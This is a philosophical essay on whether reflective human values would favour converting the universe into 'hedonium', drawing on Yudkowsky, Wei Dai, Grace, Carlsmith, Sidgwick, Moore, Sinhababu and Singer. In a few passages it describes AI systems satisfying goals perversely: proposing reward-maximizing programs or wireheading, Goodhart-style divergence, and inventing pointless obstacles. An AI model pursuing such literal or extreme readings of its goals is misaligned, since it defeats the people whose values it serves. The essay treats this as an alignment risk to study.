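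Hedonium would also have slightly more of the goods on Frankena's list than the fourth premise suggests. Besides pleasure, it would contain contentment, a good deal of peace and, if its minds feel anything, consciousness. If its minds were all alike, they would also have equal shares of these goods, though this is probably not what Frankena meant by justice. Hedonium would still lack knowledge, love, achievement and adventure, so the argument is about as strong if the premise says that hedonium satisfies only a few of our values.

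Even happiness may be complicated. In an example on Arbital, a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a perfect simulated world. The programmer objects that relationships ought to be real, so the AI asks what makes a relationship a good one. Each of the programmer's answers adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones. A hedonist, however, would accept the AI's first suggestion if the tiny programs could feel pleasure.

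Arbital also gives a mathematical reason to doubt that any clever principle could shorten the list. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description. Arbital says that fewer than one in 1,024 could be compressed to 990 bytes, but the share is much smaller, about one in 10²⁴, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits. If a full description of human values were a random string, it would almost certainly not compress to the word "pleasure".

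But the description of human values isn't random. Astronomers filled many books with the positions of the planets before Newton derived their orbits from a few laws. Hedonists think human values can also be derived from something simple. Their critics disagree, and we can't settle the dispute by counting strings.

### Losing boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that leaving out just one value could ruin the future. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It replays one superb experience until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Another mind wants all the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either.

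Hedonium has both faults. In *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay from the same month, Yudkowsky ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three values whose loss would most reduce the future's value. A universe of hedonium might keep only consciousness of these.

But it isn't clear that anyone would be bored. A hedonium mind without memory couldn't tell that it was repeating an experience, and it wouldn't mind the repetition. Yudkowsky himself points out that human boredom is selective, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing. A hedonist could argue that bliss should be exempt from boredom too.

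We can count the repetition as a loss only if we think a universe can be worse for being monotonous even when the monotony bothers nobody in it. Many people think something like this. A library with a million copies of one novel seems a poor library, even if each reader only borrows one book. But this is a judgement about the whole collection, and people's tendency to get bored doesn't establish it.

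Yudkowsky also argues that our kind of boredom is an accident of evolution. Most possible agents would explore for a while and then spend nearly all their time on the best option they had found. He is warning that an advanced AI won't automatically share our love of novelty. The warning seems right, but the argument behind it is awkward for anyone who also expects people to still love novelty after thinking hard about where that love came from.

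### Would reflection keep all this?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on LessWrong, was not sure that the complexity of human values rules hedonium out. Dai accepted that our apparent values are complicated and that evolution explains why. But if our real values are the ones we would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state in which our judgements and principles no longer conflict, Dai saw no particular reason, in evolutionary psychology or elsewhere, to think that they must be complicated too. Most of our apparent values could be mere behaviour, which we would discard after enough thought.

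Dai tested this on boredom. Boredom is clearly an emotion that affects what people do, but Dai saw no good reason to turn it into a preference about the future, and sometimes wished to get bored less easily. Dai did feel some aversion to a future in which everyone could enjoy the same thing forever, and traced it to a dislike of things that look too easy. That dislike seemed to come from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, which Dai didn't consider a good basis for deciding what to do with the universe.

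One reply is that a simple result would be an astonishing coincidence. A brain contains enormous detail, and expecting it all to produce one simple goal is like expecting the air in a room to be packed into a corner in a neat grid. Dai answered that much of the detail plainly has nothing to do with values. For example, the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome doesn't express what they want from life, and how easily someone gets hooked on gambling isn't one of their ideals. Reflection will surely discard some of the complexity, so the opponent of hedonium needs an argument that a lot of it would remain.

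A better reply is that some values give people reasons to keep them. A father who loves his daughter doesn't want to become indifferent to her, so his love will affect his decision about which values to keep. Someone who enjoys variety will likewise be reluctant to give up enjoying it. A sceptic can answer that beliefs may also give people reasons to keep them. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may treat every denial as further proof, and we don't think better of his belief for that. This is a fair point about beliefs, because the conspiracy theorist can be wrong about the facts, but it is much less clear what the father is getting wrong.

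Dai's standard also creates a problem for hedonism. Dai suggested that people begin with intuitions and need reasons to turn them into preferences, rather than beginning with preferences and looking for reasons to discard some. If intuitions about boredom need a reason, so do intuitions about pleasure, and someone who applied the test evenly might end up with no preferences about the distant future. A hedonist has to explain why pleasure passes the test when boredom fails it. Dai's objection doesn't include that explanation. It was meant only to show that we lack a general argument against people who think their values are simple, not to defend hedonium.

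Hedonism isn't as simple as it sounds, either. A hedonist has to decide whether two identical copies of a blissful mind contain twice as much pleasure as one, whether a program that stores its reward as a number feels better when the number is bigger, and how much of a mind an engineer can remove before its pleasure stops counting. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into camps that want "hedonium-1", "hedonium-2" and so on, and that consider each other's versions nearly worthless.

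These questions would make hedonism hard to write into an AI, but they aren't reasons to value friendship or novelty for their own sake. A person could answer all of them and still want only bliss.

### Many values, one outcome

Even if reflection preserves everything on Frankena's list, our idealized preferences could still favor hedonium, according to another of Dai's objections. Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human plus an enormous desire to fill the universe with orgasmium. As long as the alien can't do this, he makes friends, enjoys music and seems like anyone else. But if he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, it fills the universe with orgasmium. So values at least as complex as ours can lead to a very simple outcome.

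Humans aren't obviously like the alien, but Dai thought we might resemble it in that most of our desires don't scale well with resources. A person with a whole galaxy to use will soon have enough food and houses, and probably enough friends. If only a few of our desires remain unsatisfied then, those few will determine what happens to all the other galaxies.

A toy model shows when this leads to a uniform universe. In it, an AI has 100 galaxies to use on someone's behalf. A galaxy of hedonium produces 10 units of pleasure and nothing else. A galaxy of happy civilization produces 1 unit each of pleasure, friendship and knowledge. If the AI turns *x* galaxies into hedonium and the rest into happy civilization, total pleasure is *P* = 100 + 9*x*, while total friendship *F* and total knowledge *K* are each 100 − *x*.

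Suppose first that there are no diminishing returns, and that the person cares twice as much about a unit of friendship or knowledge as about a unit of pleasure:

*U* = *P* + 2*F* + 2*K*

Each galaxy of civilization is then worth 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and each galaxy of hedonium is worth 10. The AI should convert all 100 galaxies to hedonium, even though this person has three separate values and gives a unit of pleasure less weight than a unit of friendship or knowledge. If friendship and knowledge each counted five times as much as pleasure, a galaxy of civilization would be worth 11 and the AI should convert none. At a weight of 4.5, the two kinds of galaxy are worth the same. At any other weight, the person wants all 100 galaxies to be the same kind.

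Diminishing returns change this. The square roots in the table mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the numbers in front of them keep a universe without hedonium at 500 in every row.

| What has diminishing returns | Utility | No hedonium | All hedonium | Best number of hedonium galaxies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | *P* + 2*F* + 2*K* | 500 | 1,000 | 100 (utility 1,000) |
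| Everything | 10√*P* + 20√*F* + 20√*K* | 500 | 316 | 29 (utility 527) |
| Friendship and knowledge | *P* + 20√*F* + 20√*K* | 500 | 1,000 | 95 (utility 1,044) |
| Pleasure | 10√*P* + 2*F* + 2*K* | 500 | 316 | 3 (utility 501) |

The person wants a real mixture when everything has diminishing returns, but when only friendship and knowledge do, they want five galaxies for civilization and hedonium everywhere else. Even if the AI had a million galaxies, it should still leave only five for civilization, so the share of hedonium approaches 100% as the number of galaxies grows. This looks a lot like Bostrom's proposal to preserve the Milky Way and convert the rest, even though the person values friendship and knowledge for their own sake.

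But if pleasure is the value with diminishing returns, hedonium gets three galaxies out of 100. Dai didn't claim to know which human values scale, and it isn't obvious that pleasure does. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes "saturationism", a view that William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has defended. On this view, value still depends on welfare, but more lives stop adding value once there are enough similar ones. Hedonium minds would probably be very similar, so a saturationist would soon have enough of them, though a classical utilitarian never would. Knowledge might also scale, if there is always more mathematics to discover.

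All four rows add values together, and Dai warned that the objection depends on doing so. Yudkowsky's remark about discovery suggests that some values multiply. Suppose a galaxy's worth is its pleasure times its friendship times its knowledge. A galaxy of civilization scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and a galaxy of hedonium scores 10 × 0 × 0 = 0. The AI should then build no hedonium, however efficiently it produces pleasure.

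The strongest objection to hedonium in the complexity argument is that values multiply, but the strict version, in which pleasure is worth nothing without the other goods, is hard to believe. A newborn baby enjoying a warm bath has no friends and knows almost nothing, yet few people would say that the baby's pleasure is worthless. Yudkowsky requires both the discovery and the joy only for full value, so pleasure alone could still have some value.

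If bare pleasure has any value, the efficiency of hedonium matters. As an illustration, Häggström compared 10²⁴ thriving beings in the Milky Way with 10⁴⁵ blissful ones. Without diminishing returns, a blissful being could count for a trillionth as much as a thriving one and the hedonium would still be worth a billion times more in total. So anyone who wants their many values to rule out hedonium has to hold that bare pleasure has either diminishing returns or no value at all.

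### How fragile is value?

In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), the AI researcher Katja Grace questions Yudkowsky's claim that losing one value can ruin everything. She notes that the usual examples involve somebody writing down a list of values and forgetting a whole item, such as consciousness or boredom, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces makes much smaller mistakes, and most of the faces it generates look like faces. A system that learned about human flourishing from examples might do similarly well. Grace suspects that even a written description could come quite close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

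She also doubts that a small error would mean losing everything. The worry makes most sense if one AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can correct them, and the outcome depends on whether they do so fast enough. The world already contains corporations and political movements whose aims don't match human values, and laws and social pressure restrain them to some extent. By the time anyone's values become permanent, the result might be a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one possible.

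Several people replied that closeness is hard to define. Two descriptions of a good life may seem nearly the same to a human but be far apart in an AI's representation of them. A system that recognizes ordinary pictures of cats may respond most strongly to an image that looks like noise, so an AI that searched for the most flourishing world by its own measure might find something equally strange. Dai replied that people don't know what they value in unfamiliar situations, which leaves an AI with little to learn from. This problem applies to hedonium, which is very different from anything people have experienced.

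Carlsmith explains the general worry, called extremal Goodhart, that two standards can agree in all ordinary cases but diverge when someone pushes them to extremes. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then split towards opposite ends of the Bay Area. Utilitarians and their opponents agree that we should give to charity and shouldn't rob the poor, but in Alexander's extreme case the utilitarians tile the universe with rats on heroin. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because nobody has said enough about when and why the agreement breaks down.

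A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, treats current AI systems' good behaviour in situations outside their training as somewhat reassuring, even if strange drives produce it.

Grace's doubts give little support to hedonium, however. She is defending values that are slightly off, whereas hedonium leaves out nearly everything on Frankena's list. If forgetting boredom is like forgetting the nostrils when drawing a face, choosing hedonium is like drawing only the nostrils. This comparison assumes that the other things on the list are valuable in themselves, which hedonists deny because they think only pleasure is.

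Fragility doesn't favour either side on that question. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and that more reflection probably wouldn't make people's views less demanding. If so, a hedonist will think a galaxy of poets is nearly a total waste, and a lover of poetry will think the same of a galaxy of hedonium. Carlsmith has friends who endorse endlessly repeated bliss, and he observes that nobody has yet defended the assumption that these friends and Yudkowsky would agree on reflection.

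The phrase "nearly a total waste" can also mislead. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value needn't be barren. Our own world without any suffering might have no more value than that. So Yudkowsky's "almost nothing of worth" is a stronger claim than saying that most of the possible value would be lost. His examples support it only for people who already see no worth in repeated bliss.

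### An unsafe guess

The complexity argument gives a good reason not to build hedonium based on what we know now, since an AI couldn't undo the conversion if idealized people turned out not to want it. Dai hesitated to publish his point about simple outcomes for a similar reason. He thought that people who underestimate the complexity of their values are arguably in more danger than people who overlook his objection.

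The same reasoning is also a reason not to write Frankena's list into an AI, and it doesn't depend on human values being complex. A commenter on Arbital's page pointed out that even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, we still wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact specification of that goal. Since this caution would be wise even for a species that wanted only diamond, it can't be evidence that humans want more than pleasure.

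The argument needs two further claims to show that reflection would reject hedonium. The first is that people would keep their other values after thinking hard about where those values came from. The second is that those values would combine in a way that keeps pleasure from taking over when resources are vast. Both may well be true, but the essays mostly assume them.

Arbital uses a more modest definition, under which complexity of value is true if nobody has a reliable way to know in advance a simple goal that would give an AI enough of what is valuable. That could be true even if everyone, after a thousand years of thought, turned out to want hedonium.

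## Does careful reflection leave pleasure as the only thing worth wanting?

Wei Dai left it to hedonists to explain why pleasure should survive reflection when other values don't. Hedonists had offered explanations long before anyone imagined hedonium, and Henry Sidgwick's is probably the most careful.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick modified Hobbes's idea that people call good whatever they desire, because people sometimes want champagne that they know will disagree with them, or revenge when they would do better to make peace. Even when nothing bad follows, what they wanted can disappoint them. Sidgwick therefore asked what a person would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. Someone who merely knows that champagne will give them a headache has only the intellectual part of that forecast.

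Another problem is that some choices change what a person wants. A man who sinks into idle comfort may never regret it, because comfort has dulled his desire for anything better. Sidgwick didn't want to say that such a man had chosen well if he lived as a "contented pig" until he died. So on his version, your good is what you would want now if you correctly foresaw and fully imagined where every course open to you would lead.

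If the test were whether people regretted the choice afterwards, turning them into hedonium would pass automatically, because hedonium's minds couldn't regret anything. A lobotomy that removed the capacity for regret would pass for the same reason. Under Sidgwick's definition, hedonium has to appeal to people as they are before the change.

Sidgwick gave an early account of idealized preferences, defining a person's good as what they would desire if they were fully informed. The definition doesn't mention pleasure, so on this account, whether fully informed people would want only pleasure is a question about psychology. Sidgwick thought the definition admissible but preferred another, on which a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were "in harmony with reason". A gambler who foresaw every loss and still wanted to gamble would be pursuing his good on the first definition,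 but perhaps not on the second.

### The cool hour

Sidgwick accepted that people want things other than pleasure. Someone might prefer a painful truth to a comfortable fiction, or freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude. He thought such people wanted a real relation between themselves and something outside their own minds, whereas a cruder hedonist would say they secretly expected more pleasure. If the person who chose the painful truth later discovered that it was false, he would think he had made a mistake, even though the discovery couldn't change what the experience had been like.

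Sidgwick asked whether such relations are worth having for their own sake. He argued that when we "sit down in a cool hour", in Joseph Butler's phrase, we can justify the importance of truth, freedom or beauty only by the happiness they bring to sentient beings. Without the feelings that accompany it, knowledge is just a match between someone's beliefs and the world, and Sidgwick found this no more desirable in itself than a material object that nobody will ever perceive.

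Sidgwick also looked for support in common sense. People seem to praise things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. They honour science most when it proves useful, and complain about wasted effort when it seems unlikely ever to be useful. In the Victorian debate over vivisection, both sides mostly argued about its effects on happiness and suffering. Sidgwick thought it would be paradoxical to keep wanting freedom if we were certain it did nothing for general happiness. But he admitted that this evidence couldn't be conclusive, since several cultivated people did value knowledge and art apart from the pleasure in them.

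Sidgwick thought that so many people dislike the idea that only happiness is good because the word "pleasure" reminds them of its coarser kinds, and because they hear a recommendation of selfishness when he means everyone's happiness. He also thought that aiming only at pleasure is often self-defeating, since nobody can have the pleasures of friendship without caring about a friend. A sensible hedonist will therefore pursue truth and beauty for their own sakes, as a policy.

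This last point gives Sidgwick's hedonist a practical reason to keep art and science, but the reason depends on a human limitation. People can get many of their pleasures only by loving things other than pleasure. An engineer who could produce pleasure directly wouldn't need those other things, so the hedonist would lose this reason for keeping truth and beauty once hedonium became possible. Common sense would also become less useful as evidence, because it developed among people for whom knowledge, freedom and happiness usually came together, and who never had to choose between a civilization and a much larger quantity of bare pleasure.

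### Moore takes the goods apart

In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore replied that Sidgwick had done only half of the experiment. Sidgwick had imagined knowledge without pleasure and found nothing worth wanting, but he hadn't imagined pleasure without anything else.

To judge how good a thing is, Moore pictured it existing entirely alone. He asked whether it would be very good if there were "mere consciousness of pleasure, and absolutely nothing else", however much of it there was, and he was sure that it wouldn't. Moore asked this 111 years before Bostrom's book, and it is very nearly the question of whether to fill the universe with hedonium.

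The disagreement turns on a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that enjoying a sunset is worth 10, and that seeing the sunset without any enjoyment is worth 0. Sidgwick's reasoning suggests that the pleasure must be worth all 10. But Moore held that a whole can have more or less value than its parts would have separately, which he called the principle of organic unities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives his formula for the value of a whole:

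*V* = *a* + *b* + *c*

Here *a* and *b* are the values the parts have on their own, and *c* is whatever value comes from combining them. The pleasure might be worth 1 and the sight 0, with 9 added by combining them. Sidgwick's observation that the sight alone is worth nothing fits this as well as it fits his own view, so it can't be a reason to prefer his.

Moore's principle doesn't rule out hedonium by itself, since with these numbers eleven units of bare pleasure would still be better than one enjoyed sunset. To rule out hedonium no matter how efficiently an AI could make it, we also need Moore's judgement that enjoying beauty is immeasurably better than bare pleasure.

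Moore also found the appeal to common sense unconvincing. Even if people praised things exactly in proportion to the pleasure they produced, pleasure might only be a good sign of value, as a long queue outside a restaurant can be a sign of good food without being what people come for. Moore also thought that Sidgwick had to accept some conclusions that common sense would reject. On Sidgwick's view, if endless sexual indulgence of the lowest kind produced the greatest possible pleasure, a world with that and no affection or beauty would be heaven, and all human effort should go towards creating it.

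### Plato's oyster

In the same chapter, Moore retells an exchange from Plato's *Philebus* that comes close to Bostrom's description of hedonium. Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures, and would need nothing else. Socrates replies that without memory, Protarchus couldn't recall having been pleased, without true opinions, he couldn't think he was pleased now, and without reason, he couldn't expect to be pleased later. Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster, and Protarchus has no answer.

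In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates tells Protarchus that a life of pleasure without thought or memory would be the life of an oyster. Protarchus could have replied that an oyster might feel great pleasure, since Socrates had removed only the thoughts about pleasure. A contented cat presumably has no thoughts about its contentment. Moore used the passage to argue that pleasure without consciousness of it would be nearly worthless, but he conceded that most hedonists had meant conscious pleasure. So the oyster is a problem for hedonium mainly if a mind needs some self-awareness to feel anything, or if we value self-awareness for its own sake.

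Moore's method also gives a different result for pain. Most of us would think a universe containing nothing but agony was terrible, even if the minds in it had no memories and no plans for the agony to interrupt. A hedonist will say that if bare pain is terrible, bare pleasure should be wonderful. Moore didn't accept this symmetry. He thought pain was a very great evil and pleasure alone a slight good at best, and he didn't mind that this made his theory less tidy. Someone who agreed with him would want an AI to end suffering everywhere but would have little interest in having it make hedonium.

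Hedonists can use the method against other goods too. If a universe contained only robots that had accurate beliefs and always kept their promises to each other but felt nothing, it is hard to see why anyone should care whether it existed. Moore can reply that knowledge and loyalty have value only in combination with some experience. But then not every good on the list is valuable by itself.

Moore seems to have lost one of his values this way. In *Principia Ethica*, he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one full of mountains, sunsets and stars, and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world exist. Later in the same book, he wrote that beauty by itself had little value and perhaps none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the time of his *Ethics* (1912) he held that every intrinsic good involves consciousness,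 and perhaps some pleasure too.

So reflection did narrow the list of goods. But in *Principia Ethica* it still left Moore with the enjoyment of beautiful things and the love of other people as by far the greatest goods, while Sidgwick kept only happiness. Both men were unusually careful and knew the subject thoroughly. If calm reflection can lead to either view, we can't assume that more of it would lead everyone to Sidgwick's.

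Sidgwick also challenged anyone who believes in several goods to give a standard for weighing them against each other and against happiness. He had never found one that deserved serious consideration. Moore answered that philosophers shouldn't seek unity and system at the expense of truth. The challenge has even less force against idealized preferences than against a theory of the good. A woman who would give up one holiday, but not two, to learn how the universe began has provided a rough exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge. An AI could use her exchange rates without finding a principle behind them, provided they were reasonably consistent.

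### Can introspection settle it?

Sidgwick and Moore both appealed to their readers' intuitions. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), tries to avoid this stalemate by showing that one moral belief has a better source than all the others. His "Reliability Argument" goes roughly as follows:

1. A way of forming beliefs is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it produces are likely to be true.
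2. Introspection, or attending to what an experience is like, reliably tells us that pleasure is good.
3. Nothing else is a reliable independent source of moral beliefs.
4. Therefore pleasure is probably the only good thing.

If some process gives you 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, you should be 95.4% confident in the next one, other things being equal. Sinhababu thinks introspection has an excellent record on ordinary matters, such as whether sounds have volume, so he also trusts it about the goodness of pleasure. Similarly, Galileo could trust his telescope about the moons of Jupiter because he had tried it on distant objects on Earth.

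Our other moral beliefs have a much worse record. Many societies have thought it right to slaughter their neighbours, and many others have thought it monstrous. They can't all be correct, so whatever process produces such beliefs must produce many false ones. Sinhababu adds that evolution would have favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Careful reasoning can't correct these errors, because a valid inference from a false moral belief may lead to another false one.

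One weak point in the argument from introspection is its use of the word "good". We know by introspection that pleasure *feels* good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out, it doesn't follow that pleasure *is* good, and even if it did, this would show only that pleasure is one of the good things. Introspecting on a pleasant experience can't show that other things, such as friendship, have no value.

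The case against friendship therefore depends on the third premise. But if our belief in the value of friendship comes from an unreliable source, we should ignore that source and leave open whether friendship is valuable. Suppose there are ten candidates besides pleasure, and each has an independent 10% chance of being good in itself once we set everyone's intuitions aside. The chance that none is good in itself is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so pleasure probably isn't the only good thing. If each candidate has a 5% chance, the chance that none is good in itself rises to about 60%.

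A hedonist can say that both percentages are far too generous to goods other than pleasure, and that we should dismiss any good whose value we have no evidence for. Simplicity favours this reply, and Sinhababu appeals to simplicity when he suggests that pleasure and goodness are the same thing. But simplicity is only one of the things we want from a theory. Even at 60%, an AI that converted every galaxy into hedonium would be taking a 40% chance of destroying something valuable.

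### A choice or a discovery?

People who doubt that there are objective moral truths have a more fundamental reply. They can agree that pleasure is good, in the sense that there is usually nothing wrong with it and we often come to want it. But hedonism is the much stronger view that nothing without pleasure is desirable in itself, that ignoring any pleasure is a mistake, and that more pleasure is always better. These are claims about how to treat pleasure throughout one's life, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn them just from how pleasure feels.

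Suppose someone offers you millions of years of happiness if you first spend several decades doing exhausting work. You might accept at once. Your sister might prefer a short and easy life, though she would work just as hard for her children. She could understand the offer and feel pleasure as vividly as you do, and still refuse. A hedonist who says she is mistaken needs evidence beyond her refusal.

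Sinhababu's use of disagreement also assumes that there is a single moral truth for people to get wrong. Two doctors who give contradictory diagnoses can't both be right, but if you devote your life to pleasure and your sister devotes hers to her children, perhaps neither of you is mistaken. On this view, hedonism can be a reasonable personal choice, and introspection may help someone make it, but introspection wouldn't lead everyone to it.

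Sinhababu's "Universality Argument" is also meant to explain why the truth would be the same for everyone. It holds that something is good if it should please every possible being with moral feelings, and that it should please them if it makes their pleasure accurate. Sinhababu treats accuracy as sameness, so a portrait is accurate if it looks like the sitter, and "vroom vroom" is accurate if it sounds like a car. Your pleasure is the same as a stranger's, so when you hope that the stranger will be happy, the pleasure in your hope accurately represents theirs. Since this holds for every possible being, he concludes that goodness is pleasure.

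Feelings don't usually seem to fit their objects by resembling them, as portraits do. Fear of a bear is appropriate if the bear is dangerous, and it doesn't become more appropriate if the bear is frightened too. Sinhababu would answer that only sameness between a feeling and its object gives every possible being the same standard, since what is dangerous to one may be harmless to another. That helps only if we already think morality must have one standard for all possible beings, and some people may not.

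If a mother would still put her children first after considering Sinhababu's arguments, an AI that followed idealized preferences would count her preference. The arguments matter to such an AI only to the extent that they would change what people want.

### Singer changes his mind

Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian, moved to hedonism after decades as a preference utilitarian, aiming to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. He recalls in *Twenty Questions*, an interview for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, that he still held this view, with some doubts, when he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek began writing a book about Sidgwick. Her criticism of preference utilitarianism, which drew on Sidgwick, and her reply to the experience machine gave him the "final push" into hedonistic utilitarianism.

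According to a review of *The Point of View of the Universe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Singer concedes that his earlier theory was no advance on Sidgwick's. He is more cautious in the interview, where he says he is "currently inclined" to accept happiness or pleasure as the ultimate good. He also says that the number of intelligent people who reject utilitarianism somewhat reduces his confidence in it.

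This is a real example of reflection leading from a desire theory to hedonism, but not a typical one. Singer was already a utilitarian who accepted that we should add up everyone's good impartially, and he changed his mind only about what that good consists of. He was also writing a book in defence of Sidgwick at the time, and a philosopher who had spent those years defending Moore might have reached a different conclusion.

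Singer had also given up Hume's view that all practical reasoning must start from a desire, which he had held for many years. Derek Parfit's arguments helped persuade him that some reasons apply to us whatever we want. Singer doesn't say that this led to his hedonism, but it may have made the change easier. Someone who thinks all reasons come from desires has an obvious motive for identifying the good with what people desire, and loses that motive if they stop believing the premise.

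Singer's new view seems to lead towards hedonium, although he doesn't discuss it in the interview. He rejects John Stuart Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. He also leans towards thinking that extra happy lives make the world better, even when this implies Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. He still has a hedonist reason to recommend poetry over simple games, because people tire of games while the pleasures of poetry have no limit. But that reason, like Sidgwick's policy of loving truth for its own sake, applies only to creatures that get bored, and a mind engineered never to tire of a single note wouldn't need poetry.

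### Improving the world until nothing is missing

Sidgwick and Sinhababu tried to show that goods other than pleasure lose their value when we examine them. In *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), Häggström describes a way of arriving at something like hedonium without deciding that pleasure is the only good. He presents it as a possible contradiction in human values, and as a worry about CEV in particular.

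Häggström describes a future in which everyone lies in bed on life support, never communicating, while electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains keep them in the greatest possible bliss. He expects nearly everyone to find this absurd, and thinks the reason is that these people have nothing to strive for. He concludes that we want a future in which people have something to strive for, which he calls F1.

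If people in F1 are striving for something, they must lack it. F2 is just like F1 except that they have it. F2 must be better, or the thing wasn't worth striving for. If there is still something worth striving for in F2, there is an even better F3, and so on. Häggström fears that the sequence soon ends with the beds and electrodes, or with something equally meaningless. In that case, no future would satisfy us, and an AI that tried to extrapolate our wishes would find only deeper contradictions.

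If every step is an improvement, and if a series of improvements always ends in something better than the starting point, then the future with the electrodes (E) is better than F1. But we began by saying that F1 is better than E. These claims can't all be true, and a hedonist will say we should give up our distaste for the electrodes. Häggström doesn't draw that conclusion, and he isn't sure how serious the problem is.

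The step from F1 to F2 is easier to resist than it looks. Suppose that in F1 a mountaineer is trying to reach a summit. Häggström's F2 is supposed to differ only in that she has reached it. But if a helicopter took her up, F2 would also lack the climb, which may have been most of what she wanted. A commenter on Häggström's post similarly suggested that the whole process of pursuing a goal may be good for us, including choosing it, working out how to reach it, getting through unexpected trouble, and looking back on how we have changed. Someone who values that whole process won't think a future is better merely because it contains more achieved goals.

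This doesn't apply to every goal. People trying to cure a child's cancer want the child to be well, and would be delighted if someone else found the cure first. Keeping the disease so that researchers had something to do would be grotesque. Häggström's step is therefore an improvement when people mainly want the result, but often not when they want to achieve it themselves. A plausible sequence of steps would eliminate diseases but still leave people mountains to climb.

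The sequence also need not end with electrodes. People in F1 might lack a cure, a reconciliation with a brother or a proof of some theorem. If each future supplies one of these and keeps what came before, the last has healthy people, reunited families and many proven theorems. Its people may have run out of projects, which could be a problem, but they aren't lying alone in bed. For the sequence to end with people alone in bed with electrodes, some steps have to take away friends and activities in exchange for pleasure, and a person who isn't already a hedonist can refuse those steps.

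The sequence also doesn't have to end, since achieving one thing often makes another possible. Each future could be better than the last, with no best one. This would be a problem for an AI that had to find the best possible future, but not for one that only had to find a very good one.

The commenter noticed that valuing the whole sequence makes the theory of a good life more complicated, and so harder to give to an AI without the AI finding some perverse way to comply. An AI told to provide striving, for example, might create endless pointless obstacles.

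### Believing it and wanting it

Even if one of these arguments works, and everyone comes to believe after enough reflection that only pleasure is good, some people might still want other things.

Singer's interview contains a small example. When the editors ask why he hasn't donated a kidney, he agrees that donating would harm him much less than it would benefit someone on dialysis, and that his failure to donate isn't ethically defensible. He mentions an estimate that the operation carries a 1 in 4,000 risk, but doesn't use it as an excuse. He says he gives more weight to his own interests and his family's than he should. His desires still don't match his beliefs, even though he has had most of a lifetime to align them and is better at this than most people.

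In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) endorse a distinction between motivating reasons, which move people to act and require a desire, and normative reasons, which count in favour of acting whether or not a person has such a desire. A person might therefore have an overwhelming normative reason to create hedonium, know it, and feel no inclination to do so.

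Sinhababu goes further and argues that moral beliefs can't create new desires by themselves. People keep eating meat even when they believe it is wrong. Attempts to change people's sexual orientation have repeatedly failed, even when the participants sincerely thought the change would make them morally better. If he is right, his own arguments for hedonism might convince all of humanity without changing anyone's basic desires.

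A father might believe that his daughter's life is good only because of the pleasure in it, and that her atoms could contain far more pleasure as hedonium. He may still want her to live more than he wants anything else. An AI would convert her into hedonium if it followed his beliefs about value, but not if it followed his desires.

The father's belief can still influence what he desires if he also has a general wish to do whatever is right. Sinhababu accepts that such a wish, together with a belief about what is right, can motivate people. The father would then want hedonium as a means of doing right, and this desire would compete with his love for his daughter. He might well act on it when deciding what happens to a distant galaxy, where nobody he loves lives, but not when deciding what happens at home.

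CEV also depends on what he would want if he were more the person he wished he were. If he regards his love as a weakness and wishes he cared only about what is good, his idealized self might want hedonium everywhere. If he is glad to love her more than his theory allows, what he believes is good and what he wants would still differ after the extrapolation.

Conversely, someone may want nothing but pleasure without believing that pleasure is objectively good, and may want it only for themselves. This person would gladly accept the electrodes but might make no effort to fill a galaxy with hedonium that somebody else would enjoy.

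Sidgwick's two definitions of a person's good treat the father's love for his daughter differently. Under the first, his good is what he would want with full foresight, and his love counts because knowing the future need not remove it. Under the second, his good is what he would want if his desires were in harmony with reason. If reason recommends only happiness, his love then counts only as far as it makes somebody happier. But an AI would have to know what reason recommends before it could apply the second definition, and the point of consulting idealized preferences was to avoid having to tell it that.

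## Would idealized desire follow what people want or what they like?

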